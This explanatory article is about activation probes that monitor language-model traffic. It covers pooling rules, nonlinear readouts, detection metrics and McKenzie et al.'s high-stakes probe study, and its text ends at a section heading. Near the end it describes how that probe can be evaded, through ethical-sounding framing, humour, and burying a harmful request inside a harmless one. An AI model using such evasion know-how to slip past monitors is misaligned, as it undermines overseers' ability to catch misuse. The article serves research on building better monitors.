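# Token pooling and nonlinear readout as sources of gains in safety probes for language models

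## Probes, token scores and the rules for combining them

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its input. Developers use probes to monitor what people ask of a model and what it answers, for instance to catch a request for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The simplest probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's activation and average the results over the text. Researchers have since built probes that detect more. Many of these apply a small neural network to each token's activation instead of a weighted sum, and also combine the evidence from different tokens by some rule other than a plain average. An experiment can show how much of the gain comes from each change only if it varies one and holds the other fixed.

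### Activations, probes and their cost

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation.

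To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, store the activations and fit the probe until its output matches the labels as well as it can. The model's own weights stay frozen. The part of the probe that turns one activation into one number is the readout. Write $x_t$ for the activation of token number $t$. A linear readout gives that token the score

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b,$$

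where training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A nonlinear readout puts something more flexible in place of the weighted sum, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one nonlinear layer.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes to produce text. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) estimated the added work for conversations of about 440 tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe needed about 2.3 million arithmetic operations per conversation, and an attention probe needed 9 million. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which has to process the text from scratch, needed 3.4 trillion. The saving disappears if someone has to run a second large model just to obtain the activations, as Guan and colleagues did in some of their tests.

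Probes need so little computation that running them on all traffic is practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard for Claude models in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, which relied on separate classifier models.

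### From many token scores to one result

A text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations, but the training data usually have only one label for the whole text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on exchanges about chemical and biological weapons that averaged about 3,000 tokens, each labeled only as a whole, as harmful or harmless. The designer of a probe therefore has to choose a pooling rule, which combines the many token scores or activations into one result that training can compare with the label.

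Pooling across the text can recover signal that no single position keeps. A probe could instead read only the last token, which would avoid the choice of a combining rule. In the usual kind of language model, each activation depends on all the tokens before it, so the last one could in principle summarize the whole text. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that the model compresses and filters that earlier information.

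The standard rules are these, for a text of $T$ tokens.

| Rule | Score for the text | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | The final token's score stands for the whole text. |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | Every token counts equally. |
| Max | $\max_t s_t$ | The highest-scoring token decides alone. |
| Max of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1} s_t$ | The highest average over any $W$ consecutive tokens decides. |
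| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}$ | Every token counts, but higher-scoring tokens count for more. |
| Single-head attention | $\sum_t a_t (v \cdot x_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}$ | One learned vector sets each token's weight and another sets its score. |
| Multi-head attention | $\sum_h \sum_t a_{h,t} (v_h \cdot x_t)$ | Several such pairs of vectors work side by side, and the probe adds their results. |
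| Maximum of an EMA | $\max_t E_t$, with $E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha) E_{t-1}$ and $E_0 = 0$ | The peak of a running average that favours recent tokens decides. |

In softmax pooling, the temperature $\phi$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. The result is close to the mean at very high temperatures, where the weights are nearly equal, and close to the max at very low temperatures, where the top token gets nearly all the weight. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5.

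Unlike softmax pooling, attention has two learned vectors, the query $q$ and the value $v$. In softmax pooling, a token can gain weight only by scoring high, but attention can give a large weight to a token with a strongly negative score. A word that marks a request as innocent can therefore pull the whole result down. Attention is a form of learned pooling, since training fits the pooling rule along with the readout. A single-head attention probe is still small, with about twice as many parameters as a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the single-head version in 2025, and EleutherAI, an open research group, tested versions with several heads on public text-classification tasks. EleutherAI's version also adds a learned preference for early or late positions. As a preference for late positions grows without limit, all the weight moves to the final token, so last-token pooling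 is a limiting case of this probe.

The exponential moving average (EMA) comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They trained an ordinary mean probe and applied the moving average, with $\alpha = 0.5$, only during evaluation, so a probe can be trained with one pooling rule and used with another.

Here, "max pooling" always means taking the largest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses the same term for taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, which produces a composite vector that may not match any single token's vector.

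### Averaging scores and averaging activations

Some papers average the token scores, while others average the activations and score the result. Guan and colleagues write the mean probe in the latter way and McKenzie and colleagues in the former. For a linear readout the difference is only one of notation, because a weighted sum passes straight through an average:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot x_t + b) \;=\; w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t\Big) + b.$$

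Because of this identity, a researcher can store one averaged vector per text and train on that, as Cunningham and colleagues did, then apply the same $w$ to single tokens to see where in the text the score comes from. The identity also holds for attention, because its weights add up to one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attention probe as a linear classifier applied to a weighted average of activations, while McKenzie and colleagues describe a weighted average of token values, which gives the same number.

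With an MLP the identity fails. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations +2 and −2, and the probe uses a simple nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Averaging first gives 0, and the function then returns 0. Applying the function first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. So "an MLP probe with mean pooling" can refer to two different classifiers, which are easy to confuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the MLP as acting on a pooled or single-token activation, but their formula applies it to every token and then averages.

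### Where nonlinearity can enter

A probe can be nonlinear at three points, and papers often call a probe "linear" or "nonlinear" without specifying which point the label refers to.

Before pooling, the probe can apply an MLP to each token's activation, so a token's score can depend on combinations of features, such as two that signal harm only when they occur together. The sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, is a less obvious nonlinearity. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to every token score before taking the moving average, so a token scoring +60 counts hardly more than one scoring +6. Kramár and colleagues write the same rule without the sigmoid.

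Max, softmax and attention pooling are all nonlinear, the last two because their weights depend on the activations. A probe with attention pooling and linear readouts is therefore a nonlinear function of the activations, even though it has no MLP and combines features within a token only by weighted sums.

After pooling, the probe can apply an MLP to the averaged activation, but the MLP can use only the information that the average preserves. If ten tokens out of a thousand carry the evidence, they contribute one hundredth of the average that the MLP receives. A sigmoid applied after pooling turns the final score into something like a probability without changing the order of the texts, so it does not affect the measures that matter here, which depend only on that order.

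A probe can use more than one of these. The attention probe in Kramár and colleagues' study passes each activation through an MLP, then computes the attention weights from the output. Their new designs, which take a hard maximum or confine attention to short windows, keep that MLP. These probes therefore differ from a plain linear probe with mean pooling both in the pooling and in the processing before it.

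### A worked case of dilution

Suppose a linear readout gives each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage a score of +6, and every other token in the text a score of −1. In a text of 20 tokens, the mean is (60 − 10)/20 = 2.5. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it is (60 − 990)/1,000 = −0.93, close to the −1 that an entirely harmless text would get. The mean is negative for any text longer than 70 tokens, even though the readout still recognises the passage equally well. Cunningham and colleagues give this effect, called dilution, as the reason mean probes do worse on long inputs.

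The max stays at 6 in both texts, but it is also 6 for a harmless 1,000-token text in which one stray word scores +6. The table shows the results for each fixed rule when the harmful passage is unbroken and in the middle of the text.

| Rule | 20 tokens, ten harmful | 1,000 tokens, ten harmful | 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.93 | −0.99 |
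| Max | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Max of rolling means, $W = 16$ | 3.38 | 3.38 | −0.56 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 5$ | 4.62 | −0.72 | −0.97 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | 5.99 | 5.42 | 2.66 |
| Maximum of an EMA, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.5 |

He and colleagues found that probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when technical terms from biology or chemistry appear in innocent conversations. Rules that require several neighbouring tokens to score highly are less likely to be triggered by a single token, but they give slightly lower scores to passages that are actually harmful. The best rule depends on how long the harmful passages are and how common isolated high scores are, so there is no reason to expect the same rule to do best on every dataset.

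Softmax weights resist dilution only when the text is short enough. At temperature 1, the harmful passage still dominates the score in a text of 1,000 tokens, but in a text of a million tokens the ordinary tokens together outweigh it and the score falls to −0.92. Attention weights have the same kind of denominator, so they are diluted in the same way unless training has fitted a query that separates the harmful tokens from the rest by a wide enough margin.

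The example keeps the readout fixed, but real training changes it. A mean probe spreads the gradient from each label over all the tokens in the text, while a max probe passes it only through the highest-scoring token, so the two will learn different weights.

### Measures of detection

A monitor flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

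AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates, where performance matters most for a monitor. Suppose one classifier ranks 5% of harmless texts above every harmful text and the rest below every harmful text. Another ranks 95% of harmful texts above every harmless text and the remaining 5% at the very bottom. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but if only 1% of harmless texts may be flagged, the first catches no harmful texts and the second catches 95% of them.

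The strict threshold matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a monitor catches 80 of them at a 1% false-positive rate. It also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. That is far too many false alarms if each one causes a refusal. For comparison, Anthropic reports that its deployed system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. More false alarms are acceptable if the probe only selects conversations for a stronger classifier to examine, because they use extra computation but don't annoy users.

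For these reasons, many studies report the TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful texts a probe catches when it also flags 1% of harmless ones. The measure is common for other kinds of monitor too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used it for a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. At 1% FPR, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had judged potentially harmful. The measure is noisy because the threshold depends on only a few harmless texts, such as the five highest-scoring ones in a test set of 500.

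Cunningham and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC, which averages the TPR over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \mathrm{TPR}\big(10^{u}\big)\, du .$$

Log-space AUROC gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, all rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the horizontal axis. The two imaginary classifiers with equal ordinary AUROC have log-space AUROCs of 0.15 and 0.95. Chance is about 0.02 in log space, so a score of 0.3 is well above chance, though it would be worse than guessing on the ordinary scale.

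## Why pooling and nonlinear readout are hard to tell apart

Suppose two probes both average over tokens, and the one with an MLP detects more harmful texts than the linear one. The MLP may help because the model represents harm nonlinearly, or only because it gives more weight to the few tokens that matter, as a better pooling rule would. Attention over linear readouts can also compute a nonlinear function of a single token, so a gain that seems to come from better pooling may come from nonlinear readout instead.

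### How a nonlinear readout can select tokens

The 1,000-token text in the dilution example has ten harmful tokens that score +6, and the rest score −1, so its mean is −0.93. A harmless text in which every token scores −0.5 has a higher mean, so a linear probe with mean pooling ranks the harmless text as more harmful.

Now subtract 5 from each token score and, before averaging, turn negative results into zero with a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

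$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{ReLU}(s_t - 5).$$

Each harmful token contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. The harmful text scores 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the harmless one scores 0, so they are ranked correctly. Since $s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$, this is an MLP with a single hidden unit, and it uses the same direction $w$ as the linear probe. The model represents the concept linearly in this example, and the nonlinearity only discards tokens below a threshold. The mean-pooled MLP probe that Kramár and colleagues describe could learn the same selection, since its MLP acts before the averaging.

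A steeper function brings the result closer to max pooling. Because a logarithm preserves order, averaging $e^{\beta s_t}$ ranks texts exactly as the following quantity does:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t e^{\beta s_t}\Big).$$

Suppose a probe multiplies each token score by $\beta$, exponentiates it, averages the results over $T$ tokens, then takes the natural logarithm and divides by $\beta$. The result is never above the highest token score and at most $(\ln T)/\beta$ below it. For 1,000 tokens and $\beta = 5$, the gap is at most 1.4. An MLP with enough hidden units can approximate the exponential over the range of scores that occur, so an MLP with mean pooling can rank texts almost as a max probe would.

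The substitution works less well as texts get longer, because the mean still divides by the number of tokens. With ten harmful tokens in a text of 100,000, the average of ReLU(score − 5) is 0.0001. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens with one stray token at +6 averages 0.001, so it ranks higher. The max of rolling means over 16 tokens still ranks the two texts correctly.

A probe that can represent this selection may still fail to learn it. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) studied detectors of false statements in model answers that use a ReLU layer to turn each token's activation into features. It compared averaging each feature over the tokens with taking its largest value. If each feature is active on 1% of the tokens and peaks at whichever of those tokens has the longest activation vector, the paper's theorem implies that the gradient is at least 100 times as large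 with the maximum as with the mean. This gives a reason why a mean-pooled MLP might be slow to find rare evidence, although the theorem covers a single text at fixed parameters and so does not predict the outcome of a whole training run.

### How attention can combine features within a token

On a text of one token, softmax attention gives that token a weight of $e^{q \cdot x}/e^{q \cdot x} = 1$, so the output is $v \cdot x$, the same as a linear probe's. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that an attention head inside a language model is likewise linear if it lets each token attend only to itself.

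One extra token is enough to change this. Suppose the text also contains a neutral token whose query score and value are both 0. It adds nothing to the sum, but it takes a share of the weight that depends on $x$. The head now outputs

$$\frac{e^{q \cdot x}}{e^{q \cdot x} + 1}\,(v \cdot x) \;=\; \sigma(q \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If $q$ and $v$ are the same vector, this is the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in MLPs. Huben and Morris used this construction to prove that an MLP layer with $\ell$ SiLU hidden units equals the sum of $\ell$ attention heads, each of which sees only the current token and a fixed "bias" token. A rescaled SiLU comes as close to the ReLU as one likes, so ReLU layers are covered to any desired accuracy.

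Real texts can supply such a token, because many models begin every text with the same marker. No tokens come before the marker, so its activation is the same every time. If the probe reads the marker, training can set $q$ and $v$ so that the marker's query score and value are close to zero.

With two heads, attention can solve exclusive-or, the textbook problem that defeats any weighted sum. Let a token have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either +1 or −1, and suppose the label depends on whether they agree. A linear readout gives the two agreeing cases the same total score as the two disagreeing cases, so it can never rank both cases of one kind above both of the other. Now let one head have query score $2x_1$ and value $x_2$, and let the other have query score $-2x_1$ and value $-x_2$. With one neutral token present, they add up to

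$$\sigma(2x_1)\,x_2 - \sigma(-2x_1)\,x_2 \;=\; \tanh(x_1)\,x_2 .$$

For small $x_1$ this is close to the product $x_1x_2$. In the four cases of exclusive-or it is exactly 0.76 times the product:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Head with query score $2x_1$ | Head with query score $-2x_1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.76 |
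| −1 | −1 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The total is positive when the features agree and negative when they differ, even though both readouts are linear and the probe has no MLP. A single head that reads only these two features cannot separate the two cases. Its output has the same sign as $v \cdot x$, which flips when both features flip, but flipping both doesn't change whether they agree. So the agreeing cases can't all score above the differing ones, or all below them.

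Hard maxima have the same power if the probe adds several together. If the text includes a neutral token at 0, the maximum of $v \cdot x$ over the text is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$. Two such maxima, one with $v \cdot x = x_1 + x_2$ and the other with $v \cdot x = -x_1 - x_2$, add up to 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ.

The output of the two attention heads shrinks as the text gets longer. With $n$ neutral tokens, the weight on $x$ becomes $\sigma(q \cdot x - \ln n)$. With 999 neutral tokens, the totals in the table keep their signs but shrink in magnitude from 0.76 to 0.007. Training can compensate with larger query vectors, but no single setting gives the same function of the token at every length.

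### Multiple-instance learning

The problem of learning from many items with one label is much older than probes on language models. In *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (1997), Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez illustrated it with a locksmith who must work out the shape of key that opens a supply room. Each member of staff hands over a key chain with at least one key that works, but won't say which. The practical application was drug design. A molecule can take many shapes as its bonds rotate, and only one or a few may fit the target, but the laboratory measures the activity of the molecule as a whole.

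Researchers call the collection a bag and its items instances. Under the standard rule (Maron and Lozano-Pérez, 1997), a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. A text with a sequence label is then a bag of token activations, and its label is the maximum of the unrecorded token labels.

Fitting that maximum directly causes trouble. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that gradients can vanish and that the method only works with a classifier that scores single instances. They proposed a weighted average in which a small neural network sets the weights, which is a form of learned pooling. They build on a theorem that any score that ignores the order of the instances has the form

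$$S(X) = g\Big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big)$$

for suitable functions $f$ and $g$. A plain sum is therefore a sufficient pooling rule, provided the functions before and after it are flexible enough. Averaging ReLU(score − 5) is a simple case.

A single-head attention probe also has this form. Let $f$ turn each activation $x$ into two numbers, $e^{q \cdot x}(v \cdot x)$ and $e^{q \cdot x}$. If $g$ then divides the sum of the first number over all tokens by the sum of the second, the result is exactly the attention formula. The same probe can therefore be described as learned pooling over linear scores or as a nonlinear function of each token followed by plain sums and a division.

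Ilse and colleagues say that the mean is a bad way to combine instance scores but may work well for building a bag representation that another network classifies. This distinction matters only if the probe applies a nonlinear function before or after taking the mean.

A nonlinear network sets the weights in their design. A tanh layer transforms each instance before a learned vector scores it, and a gated version multiplies the tanh output by a sigmoid. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, use gated weights, with tokens as the instances, to detect harmful responses from models that take both images and text. Their final classifier is a linear layer on the weighted average. If such a probe beats a mean probe, the cause could be the learned weighting or the nonlinear network that sets it.

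The theory fits text only roughly. Ilse and colleagues assume that instances are unordered and independent, but each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. Under the standard rule, adding an instance can turn a negative bag positive but never the reverse, but in a text, a later sentence can reveal that an alarming phrase was the title of a film. Max pooling obeys the rule because another token cannot lower the highest score. Mean and attention pooling do not obey it. Li and Zhan loosen the rule and treat a response as harmful when enough of its tokens carry harmful signals.

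### Covariance pooling

For some probes, it is impossible even in principle to say whether pooling or nonlinear readout caused the gain. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) introduced one such probe for DNA models. It averages products of pairs of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose one text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has two tokens with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features average to (0.5, 0.5) in both texts, but the average product is 0.5 in the first, where the features occur together, and 0 in the second.

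A full table of products would be very large, so the probe first projects each activation onto $k$ learned directions $l_i$ and another $k$ directions $r_j$. A linear readout with weights $W_{ij}$ then gives the score

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (l_i \cdot x_t)(r_j \cdot x_t)\Big] \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(l_i \cdot x_t)(r_j \cdot x_t)\Big].$$

The left side of the equation is a special pooling rule with a linear readout, which is how *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* presents the method. The right side is a quadratic readout of each token with mean pooling. The two sides are equal for every text, so no experiment can determine how much of the gain comes from pooling and how much from the nonlinear readout.

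This probe can read the product $x_1x_2$ directly, so it can solve exclusive-or on a single token, where softmax attention is linear and cannot. It can also pick out strong tokens. If it squares the token scores in the dilution example, the harmful text averages 1.35 and the harmless one 0.25. However, squaring ignores the sign, so a harmless text whose tokens all score −2 would average 4.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a variant to detect sabotage and deception. The variant projects each token's features onto 64 learned directions, subtracts the mean projection over the text, computes the products, and reads the resulting table through 256 further learned features. Because it subtracts the mean, it needs at least two tokens and measures how they differ from one another. It is therefore not a plain average of a function of single tokens, but the products still provide the pooling and the nonlinearity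 together.

### A crossed design

For other probes, an experiment can get further by testing all four combinations of readout and pooling. Write $A$ to $D$ for the detection scores, such as AUROC:

| | Mean pooling | Learned pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | $A$ | $B$ |
| MLP readout | $C$ | $D$ |

The interaction, $(D - C) - (B - A)$, measures how much the benefit of learned pooling changes when the readout is an MLP. It is zero if the two gains simply add up, negative if they overlap, and positive if each change works better with the other.

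Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A$ is 0.80, $B$ and $C$ are both 0.90 and $D$ is 0.91. If a researcher adds the MLP first and learned pooling second, the MLP appears to add 0.10 and learned pooling only 0.01. Reversing the order swaps these gains. The interaction of −0.09 shows that the two changes mostly deliver the same gain.

A negative interaction can also arise because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If each change independently halves the remaining error (1 − AUROC), the four AUROCs could be 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, which gives an interaction of −0.05. The interaction is zero when computed on the logarithm of the error, so it helps to report it on both scales. The interaction is also noisy because it combines four measurements. If their measurement errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single score.

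Fujikawa and Sato ran a related experiment in which they kept the MLP and changed its position. On trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B, they obtained these AUROCs:

| Position of the MLP | Mean of each coordinate | Largest value of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| After pooling | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Before pooling | 0.911 | 0.937 |

Replacing the mean with the maximum lowered the AUROC by 0.033 when the MLP came after pooling and raised it by 0.026 when the MLP came before, an interaction of 0.059. The interaction was positive in all twelve pairings of model and dataset. Moving the MLP before the mean changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 in every pairing, even though the MLP could have learned to select tokens in that position. The answers averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, so taking the mean diluted the signal only slightly, leaving the MLP little to correct.

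*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* combines several kinds of readout with last-token and mean pooling, but trains attention pooling, which is learned, only with logistic regression, which is linear. It doesn't combine learned pooling with a nonlinear readout, so the interaction between the two cannot be computed.

All four probes need the same texts and the same tokens. If only the attention probe receives the opening marker, only that probe has the neutral token it needs to act nonlinearly. The probes also need equally careful tuning. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with settings they had tuned for much larger probes and got a median AUROC of 0.814 on public datasets, where an earlier logistic regression had reached 0.944. If they had used the badly tuned probe as the baseline, the new architecture's apparent gain would have included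 0.13 AUROC that better training could supply. The optimizer matters too. In EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*, mean probes scored higher when trained with LBFGS than with AdamW, the optimizer used for the attention probes.

The probes also differ greatly in size. The table gives the number of fitted parameters in each, excluding constant terms, for 8,192-dimensional activations like those of Llama-3.3-70B.

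| Probe | Fitted values |
|---|---|
| Linear readout, mean | 8,192 |
| Linear readout, single-head attention | 16,384 |
| Linear readout, eight-head attention | 131,072 |
| MLP of width 100, mean | 819,300 |
| MLP of width 100, then single-head attention | 819,400 |
| Covariance pooling with $k = 64$ | 1,052,672 |
| Linear readout, gated attention of width 64 | 1,056,832 |

A single attention head adds one vector of the activation's width to a linear probe's parameters. An MLP of width 100 replaces the linear probe's one such vector with 100. If attention then acts on the MLP's 100 outputs, it adds only 100 more parameters. The MLP may therefore do better because it has more parameters, although with few labelled texts the extra parameters may lead to overfitting instead. Gated attention can have more parameters than the MLP even though its readout is linear.

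Even a complete crossed design leaves some doubt about the mechanism, since an MLP can select tokens and attention can combine features. Adding an MLP of width one would help. It has one more weight than a linear probe, apart from bias terms, and can compute the average of ReLU(score − 5), but it computes only one weighted sum per token, so it cannot solve exclusive-or. If it recovers most of the gain of an MLP of width 100, the gain probably comes from selecting tokens along one linear direction. If it does not, the wider MLP may be combining features or selecting tokens along several linear directions, one for each kind of harm.

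Testing both readouts on the last token alone removes selection, because each probe has only one activation to read. If the MLP still performs better with equal tuning, its advantage must come from how it reads that activation. The test does not cover evidence that the last activation does not retain.

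## Detecting high-stakes conversations with six pooling rules

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes that all have a linear readout and differ only in their pooling rule, so they covered only the top row of the crossed design. The six rules were last-token, mean, max, max of rolling means, softmax and single-head attention pooling. The probes had to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's answers or actions could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice can count, even if the user means no harm.

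### Training texts and test sets

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and the same kind of people. In the high-stakes situation of one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea. In the low-stakes situation, another class loses interest in its composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message someone might send in each situation, under instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. The texts vary in language, tone, style and length.

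McKenzie and colleagues discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as middling in stakes or rated with low confidence. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and used it to remove texts dominated by words that gave away the label.

The test texts come from six outside datasets. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. They then rated about 20 texts per dataset themselves. The last column gives the share of their ratings that matched GPT-4o's.

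| Dataset | Contents | Test texts | Mean length in tokens | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a model, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 87% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% |
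| Mental Health | Posts on social media | 540 | 170 | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 | 75% |

The synthetic training texts average 99 tokens, and the texts in two of the test sets are about eight times as long. Four datasets also have a development split, which the researchers could consult while designing the probes, but Mental Health and Aya Redteaming do not.

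All six probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tuned the training settings for each kind of probe and trained each three times with different random seeds. The rolling means covered 40 tokens.

### Attention, softmax and the mean lead

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences among them. Attention had the highest mean AUROC on the development sets, at more than 0.95, so McKenzie and colleagues used it for most of their later experiments. Softmax scored slightly higher on the test sets. The last-token probe was consistently poor. Max and max of rolling means also scored lower, except on MTS Dialog.

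Across the six test sets, the mean AUROC was about 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. The attention probe reached about 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. The test average includes two datasets that the development average does not, so the drop between the two averages does not necessarily indicate overfitting. One of these datasets, Mental Health, also helps explain why softmax overtook attention, because the softmax probe beat a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a classifier on that dataset and the attention probe did not.

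Softmax gives the cleanest comparison with the mean because both probes have the same 8,192 weights. At a temperature of 5, a token that scores 5 points above another counts only 2.7 times as much. Softmax therefore stays close to the mean unless the scores are widely spread, although training can spread them by making the probe's weights larger. That may be why the two probes perform similarly.

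Mean pooling performs best with very little training data. Attention and softmax needed about 100 examples to overtake it. Attention has twice as many weights to fit, but softmax has no more than the mean, so the number of weights cannot fully explain the delay. If the probe's direction is poorly estimated, both softmax and mean probes score tokens wrongly, but softmax also uses those scores to weight the tokens, so it gives the most weight to the wrong ones.

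Detection was much weaker at a strict threshold. At 1% FPR, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes texts, while the best language-model monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught about 55%. The probes' TPR at this threshold was low on every dataset except MT Samples. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter for a stronger monitor, a role in which an FPR of 20% to 40% could be acceptable.

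In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that training on 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it rose above 0.97, higher than any of the language-model monitors. The readout stayed linear, so much of the original shortfall came from the difference between the synthetic texts and the real ones. However, the extra examples came from the same source as the test texts, and the probe may have learned a different direction for each dataset, so the result does not show that one linear readout could do as well on all the datasets at once.

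Some of the remaining errors would persist under any pooling rule. In ToolACE, the stakes sometimes depend on where the model is in use. Even a routine task like reporting a stock price is high-stakes if a financial company trades on the answer, and the text may not include that context. On Mental Health, the probes raised false alarms on fragments such as "What's the schedule?", which contain almost no evidence for a pooling rule to combine.

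### How the attention probe weighs words

McKenzie and colleagues computed each token's query score and value in two example texts, where a high value indicates high stakes. In a text about money laundering, "money" and "launder" had the highest values. Their query scores were also high, so they contributed most to the weighted average, and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In a text about a jammer, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" received the most weight. Their values were lower, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

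Invented numbers show how this differs from the fixed rules. Suppose a text has only these three tokens:

| Token | Query score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "jammer" | 0 | +6 |
| "research" | 2 | −2 |
| "purposes" | 2 | −2 |

If the values serve as token scores, the max is 6, the softmax result at temperature 5 is 3.70 and the mean is 0.67, all positive. With attention, "research" and "purposes" each get $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of "jammer", so the reassuring words outweigh the alarming one and the result is −1.49.

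This can prevent false alarms, but it also gives users an easy way to avoid detection. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probe could miss prompts that describe unethical acts in ethical language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering". Humour sometimes lowered the score, as did a harmless setting. In one example of a harmless setting, which resembles dilution, a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then asked how to harass people on the street.

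The probe made the opposite error on a message from a user who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked whether this was very wrong. It classified the message as high-stakes, but changed its classification to low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

The likely cause is the training data, on which the word-counting classifier reached 88.9% accuracy. "Emergency" was among the words that most strongly predicted high stakes, and the filtering evidently left enough of this association for the probe to learn. In a message this short, a single token with a high value and a high query score can decide the result. Conversely, phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in situations that were high-stakes.

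A better pooling rule might not correct the "emergency" error. The readout gives the word a high score even though the next word shows that it refers to a door, so the fault could lie in the readout, the weight the query gives the word, or both. An MLP readout might learn to score "emergency" lower when the activation also indicates a building, but McKenzie and colleagues did not train one.

### Whether the stakes depend on the whole conversation

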